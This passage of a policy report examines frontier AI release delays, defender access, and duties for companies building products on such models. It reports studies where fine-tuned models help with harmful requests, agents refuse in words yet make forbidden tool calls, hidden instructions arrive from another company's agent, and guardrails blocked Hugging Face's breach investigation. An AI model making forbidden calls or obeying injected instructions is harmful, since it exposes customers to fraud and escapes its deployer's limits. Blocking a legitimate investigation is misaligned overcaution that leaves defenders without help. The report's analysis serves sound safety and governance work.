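The simplest improvement is to give more defenders access at the start. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, few of which were in the first group. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic later made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, which scans the customer's own code and returns detailed findings without giving the customer direct access to the model. An attacker who obtained an account would find this less useful than direct access, and a rival would learn less from it by distillation.

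Finding vulnerabilities faster helps little if maintainers can't keep up with the fixes. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund pays for fixes to widely used projects, for automating the work and for designs that prevent whole classes of attack. However, the money is in credits for using Claude, which can help a maintainer draft a patch but don't pay a volunteer for the time spent checking it and answering users' questions when it breaks something.

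Automatic updates shorten the last part of the delay. If they cut *h* from 60 days to 14, a 30-day head start protects 77% of systems instead of 29%, a larger gain than tripling the head start to 90 days. But one bad update can break many systems at once, so a power company might test each update on a few machines first and block outside access to the rest until the update is ready.

### Time for society to adapt

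Supporters can argue for delay even if they expect a capability to spread eventually. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best systems before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. The argument also applies outside software, since banks need time to change how they check identities and legislatures need time to write and pass laws. The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, began only on September 11, 2026, about two weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became public.

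This argument is strongest when defenders know the delay is coming and have the means to use it. Anthropic told its partners what the model could do and gave them access, and they found thousands of flaws. A surprise order gives defenders no time to plan. When the government cut off Mythos 5 in June, even vetted defenders lost access for at least two weeks.

The loss of defensive use is therefore a serious objection to delay. After the July breach by OpenAI's models, the guardrails on American frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its investigation. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.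 On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Verified access answers part of this objection. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes how Anthropic merged Glasswing and its programme for vetted security professionals into three access tiers in October. But a company under attack can't wait for approval. Defenders would need to register beforehand, and small organisations are the least likely to have done so.

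Another objection is that a delay helps foreign competitors. If an American developer leads by four months, a 30-day release delay uses up about a quarter of that lead, and customers who choose a rival may not come back. But the developer can continue its research during the delay, so it loses sales and user feedback more than technical progress. A ban on training would shrink its lead much more. Rivals may also accept short delays. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing its weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

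A long training pause could also lead to faster progress afterwards. Developers would keep buying chips and collecting ideas, so their next models might be a larger jump than they would have been without the pause. Defenders might then face two generations of attacks at once. This is a good reason not to treat a pause as a permanent reduction in risk. It is a weaker argument against holding back a finished model for a few weeks, because developers would accumulate little in that time and defenders could still fix old vulnerabilities, leaving attackers with fewer targets.

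Favouritism is harder to avoid. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing's first phase as access for a few major technology companies. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its June expansion. A security company with early access can sell a better service than a competitor without it.

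The best argument for giving a small group access first is that fixes to shared software protect people outside the group too. Anthropic says that for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which is a sensible reason to choose them. But neither a company nor a government should expect outsiders to take such choices on trust. Published criteria, a way to appeal and a list of members would let rejected applicants see whether the rules were fair. Some members' names might need to stay secret, because attackers could use the list to decide where to look for unfixed flaws.

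### Harms that more time cannot fix

Some vulnerable systems will never get a patch, because the manufacturer has closed or the device has no way to update. If 20% of systems are like this, then in the 60-day example a 90-day window protects 52% of all systems instead of 65%. No delay, however long, could protect more than 80%. The owners of the other 20% would have to replace their systems or disconnect them from the internet.

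Many attacks don't need a software flaw. At one Glasswing bank, a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to try to obtain a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer, but no patch would have removed the weakness the criminal exploited. Convincing fake videos don't need a software flaw either, and people can already make them with available models. Delaying a new model may postpone better fakes, but it doesn't remove existing ones from circulation or from the web pages that later models learn from.

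Delaying public release also does not prevent harm that occurs before release, such as the July breach of Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests.

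## What the levers do for products built on frontier models

Most people use frontier models through products that other companies have built. An online retailer that wants an agent to answer its customers, for example, might rent a frontier model through a cloud provider and fine-tune it on old support chats. It might also write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and connect tools for looking up orders, changing delivery addresses and issuing refunds. The resulting product differs in several ways from the model that a government tested.

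### What a test of the base model tells the retailer

Government tests of cyber and weapons risks may help a retailer choose a model for an agent that handles refunds, but no government evaluator checks whether the agent would refund an order to someone who never placed it. That depends on the refund tool and the retailer's rules, which the evaluators don't see.

Recent experiments suggest that the retailer should check whether its agent refuses harmful requests, even if the developer reports that its model refuses nearly all of them. Results from refusal tests look easier to transfer, but the agent may not match the model.

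### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 modified versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally helped with 0.7% of harmful requests, but this rose to between 34% and 59% after light fine-tuning on 1,600 general instructions and answers. One version began planning a bank robbery that the original had refused to discuss.

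Fine-tuning on general instructions usually weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly didn't. Support chats, in which a helpful employee answers whatever the customer asks, look more like general instructions, though the researchers didn't test them. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed could change the result by up to 26 points, so *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the safety test several times.

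Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. On activations from the end of the request, it worked as well as before in every version. Just before the answer began, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but refused less often. A monitor that reads activations at the end of the request might catch harmful requests the model no longer refuses, although a company that rents a model through the cloud usually can't see its activations.

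These models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the percentages may not apply to the retailer's agent. The developer's classifiers may also keep blocking the most dangerous requests after fine-tuning. But the problem extends beyond the smallest models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two Qwen models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one.

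Some fine-tuning preserves safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the models it came from, while three others were less safe. The retailer can't tell whether fine-tuning made its own version more or less safe without testing it.

### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

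Giving a model tools can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even without fine-tuning. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with an image. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. With tools, the rate of failing to refuse rose for every model, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5%, and GPT-5.4's from 14.6% to 16.8%.

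The researchers then swapped the zoom tool for a fake one that returned the original picture. The failure rate hardly changed, so using a tool seems to matter more than what the tool returns. They suspect that the original request has less influence as more text follows it. Failures were more common after several tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that is about to refuse is unlikely to call a tool. Repeating the original request just before the final answer was a better test. It reduced failures by 7.6% on average, and the retailer could easily add that step.

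An agent can do more damage with a refund tool than with a badly worded reply. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models with tools for finance, healthcare, education and legal work, such as placing a trade or changing a grade. When they gave each model tools and matching versions of the harmful requests it had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% of these led to an unsafe tool call. They had reworded the requests to mention the tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference from chat.

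The system prompt also affected how often a request refused in chat led to an unsafe call. The table shows the rates for three kinds of instructions.

| Model | Neutral | Reminder about safety | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

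A safety reminder almost solved the problem for Gemma but barely helped Mistral. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found similar variation in six more capable models, including versions of Claude and GPT. Changing the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. All six sometimes refused in text and made the forbidden call anyway. Because the retailer writes its own system prompt, testing the base model cannot establish how the retailer's agent will behave.

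Ordinary software can enforce some limits more reliably. Cartagena and Teixeira added a separate program that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before but leaked less personal data. The retailer's refund tool should check that the order belongs to the customer and cap the amount, whatever the model requests.

Connecting the agent to other companies' agents creates combinations that nobody has tested. If it arranges redeliveries with a courier's agent, each company may have tested its own agent, but a message from the courier's side can still contain instructions hidden by an attacker. Checking one action at a time also misses some fraud. Changing a delivery address and replacing a lost parcel are both routine, but a thief can use the two together to get a free oven.

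The retailer therefore needs to test the finished product. If 300 independent attempts to obtain an improper refund all failed, the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs would put the success rate for that kind of attempt below about 1%, at least until the model, prompt or tools changed.

### What the developer must pass on

The EU's AI Act requires a model's developer to give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. On a plain reading, the developer owes this to the retailer even if the retailer's only contract is with the cloud company. Developers that follow the EU's code on general-purpose models must answer a request for information within 14 days, according to Kennedys, a law firm.

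The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use rules, its architecture, the size and format of its inputs, and where its training and test data came from. The list doesn't include test results, which the developer must record in a separate file that the AI Office can ask to see.

The retailer could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without some results, but the Act also protects the developer's trade secrets. If the documentation is inadequate, the retailer can submit a reasoned complaint to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on general-purpose models.

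Developers often publish some test results anyway, but those results describe a particular version. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card with a warning that its findings apply only to one release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to update or replace the card. This would at least stop a company from presenting old results as its own, though according to the paper, a card can't guarantee safety after repeated changes.

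### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The retailer's fine-tuning is very unlikely to give it a model provider's duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

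Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a base model with systemic risk and 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of support chats. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning takes 3 × 10^19 operations. The fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, over 100,000 times as many. The retailer also might not count as the modifier, because the Commission suggests that control of the weights may matter when a company fine-tunes through an API.

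A company that did cross the threshold would have to document its changes and new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission, assess the modified model's risks and reduce them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to let companies build on models without excessive paperwork. It adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

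The threshold spares small companies a lot of work, but compute is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe. One of the versions that Cao and colleagues made with only 1,600 examples helped with 91.7% of harmful requests. The developer tested the original model. The retailer has no duty under the model rules to test the new one, although other laws still apply to its product. A short safety test after fine-tuning would address this risk more directly than a lower compute threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet its criterion, and it may change its approach.

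### How a mark reaches the product, and where it gets lost

The retailer doesn't have to build its own watermark if the developer puts one into the model's text. Anthropic does this, so Claude's text is already marked when it arrives through the cloud. The EU's marking code encourages developers to do this because it makes compliance easier for companies that build on their models.

The retailer's own choices can still remove the mark. For example, if it lowers the temperature to give more consistent answers to customers who ask the same question, the watermark can become unreliable on six older Claude models. Anthropic lists no such exception for its newer models.

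Length is a more common problem for customer service. A message such as "Your kettle will arrive on Thursday" is far below the code's 200-token minimum. Longer replies can lose their mark if an employee rewrites them or the retailer's software translates them.

Claude adds signed metadata only when it creates a supported file type on a platform that offers this feature. Anthropic names its services on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds among these platforms, but not Google's. If the retailer's own software turns a reply into a PDF, the file won't have Claude's signed metadata, so that software would have to add the metadata that the code expects.

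The retailer probably can't blame the developer for a missing mark. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, says a company that puts another firm's model into its own branded chatbot is very likely the provider of that system under Article 50. The European Commission's marking code lets the retailer rely on the developer's watermark and detector, but leaves it responsible for the result. This is reasonable because only the retailer knows which settings it uses and what its software does to the text afterwards.

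Without a detector, though, the retailer can't check the watermark. It could apply to join Anthropic's private preview, run a sample of long replies from the finished product through the detector, and repeat the check whenever it changes a setting.

The provider of a chatbot must also design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A hidden watermark doesn't meet that duty, and Barnes & Thornburg warns against burying the notice in the terms of service. A plain notice at the start of the chat is also more useful to the retailer's customers than a hidden mark.

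### What happened when two models disappeared

When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening of Friday, June 12, its other models kept running. According to Noqta, a technology website, active sessions ended with errors and new ones switched to Claude Opus 4.8 or another available model. Software that called Fable 5 through the API got errors until someone updated it.

If the retailer had built its agent on Fable 5, customers would have found a broken chat window on a Friday evening. An engineer could probably have switched the agent to Opus 4.8 quickly, but the replacement would have issued refunds under a system prompt that the retailer had tested only with Fable 5. The retailer would also have had to repeat any fine-tuning on the new model.

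Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the 19-day outage, so few companies could have rebuilt essential services around it. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would probably do much more damage.

*Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes a post by the MP Alistair Carns saying that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European AI research non-profit, warned that hospitals, energy providers and banks could lose necessary services without proper notice or a right of appeal. David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's council of science and technology advisers, called the order a responsible answer to serious national security concerns. Such concerns could justify acting within hours, but they don't explain why customers had no way to appeal afterwards.

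### What an emergency order would mean for essential services

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act could apply after a loss of control, or after unintended model conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million from the technology and models that took more than $100 million of compute to develop. Many large organisations are likely to depend on models of that size.

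A rough calculation shows how the length of an order matters. Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 enquiries a day, of which the agent resolves 8,000 and staff resolve 2,000. The table shows how many would go unanswered in an outage that lasted as long as the one in June, or as long as the limits proposed in the FRONTIER Act, with either no replacement or a fallback model that resolves three-quarters of the agent's share.

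| Length of outage | No fallback | With a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days, as in June | 152,000 | 38,000 |
| 45 days, a provisional order | 360,000 | 90,000 |
| 135 days, provisional and final orders | 1,080,000 | 270,000 |

An appliance retailer would lose sales and annoy customers. A hospital that used the model to draft letters could go back to typing them, but one that used it to decide which scans a doctor should read first might miss an urgent case in the queue. A bank that screened payments with the model would have to choose between letting more fraud through and delaying honest customers' payments. At a benefits office, the people waiting longest might be those with the least savings.

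Officials should weigh the harm a shutdown could cause before ordering one, but that harm doesn't by itself rule out an order. If a model is helping someone attack hospitals, keeping it available for hospital paperwork may do more harm than shutting it down. To compare the two harms, officials need to know which essential services use the model and how quickly those services could switch to an alternative.

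### Ways to limit the disruption

**Notice** is the simplest remedy. Even a day's warning would let the retailer test a replacement and bring in more staff. But attackers would also learn from a public warning that they had a day left to exploit the flaw, so an urgent order may have to take effect before it is announced. Officials could still tell customers promptly which models the order covers, how long it might last and whom to contact, without describing the flaw.

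**Graded restriction** would stop only the dangerous use. Fable 5 already sent some sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, so in June Anthropic might have redirected all code-analysis requests to Opus 4.8 and left the retailer's agent running. But that would have relied on safeguards to recognise those requests, and someone had just found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

An order based on nationality is harder to apply in part. Greenberg Traurig suggests that companies consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of AI users. If chatting with the retailer's agent counted as access to the model, the retailer might have to ask shoppers for their citizenship before the agent could answer their questions.

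**Fallback models** are the remedy companies can arrange themselves. TechRepublic describes a redundant system that switches immediately to another model. This works only if the retailer prepares the second model and tests it separately beforehand, because instructions that restrain one model may do little for another, as the Gemma and Mistral results show. A fallback from a different developer may also use a different watermark, so the retailer would need access to a second detector.

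The fallback should also be unlikely to become unavailable at the same time as the main model. In June, another Anthropic model was enough. But a wider export control could cover several American developers at once, and a European hospital with contracts with two of them could lose access to both models. Even if the fallback stayed available, thousands of companies might switch to it in the same hour and overload it.

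**Contract terms** can settle who must warn the retailer about a government order, whether the retailer keeps paying and how it gets its fine-tuning data back, but they can't override the order. The retailer bought the model through a cloud company, so it needs these promises from that company, which needs them from the developer. Staff who can still do the work without the model may help a hospital or benefits office more than any contract.

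### Products built on open-weight models

The retailer could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. A recall couldn't reach that copy, so an open model is an attractive fallback, but a large one is expensive to keep ready. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A much smaller model could handle many routine enquiries.

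A government could forbid businesses to use a model even if they run private copies that it can't delete. TechRepublic reported that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to impose a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models, saying a ban could raise costs and reduce competition. A retailer that rents an open model from a hosting company is at more risk than one that runs its own copy, because the host can shut off the model.

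Building a product on a private copy of an open model protects the product from a recall but makes it harder to fix. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, everyone who used it got the new classifier. A retailer with its own copy of an open model has to hear about a flaw, install a new version, and then repeat its fine-tuning and tests. But the retailer can also examine the model's activations, so it could try the kind of monitor suggested by Cao and colleagues' work.

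Marks depend much more on the retailer, which can deliberately leave out the watermark or never install one, although a product for people in the EU still has to mark its outputs. Signed metadata is also harder to trust when the product runs locally, because someone with access to the machine might copy the private key and sign other files with it. The European Commission's marking code relaxes its rules on protecting keys where a local installation makes secure storage impossible.

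The retailer may also get less documentation. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the usual documentation for companies that build on it, unless the model has systemic risk. According to the European Commission, a licence that requires payment above a certain number of users doesn't qualify for this exemption. The most capable open models may well exceed the threshold for systemic risk, which would also rule them out.

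Some developers may avoid the EU altogether. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, for example in its licence, and the retailer still builds the model into a product for European customers, the guidelines treat the retailer as the provider of the whole model. The retailer could then take on duties that it would not have had from fine-tuning alone.
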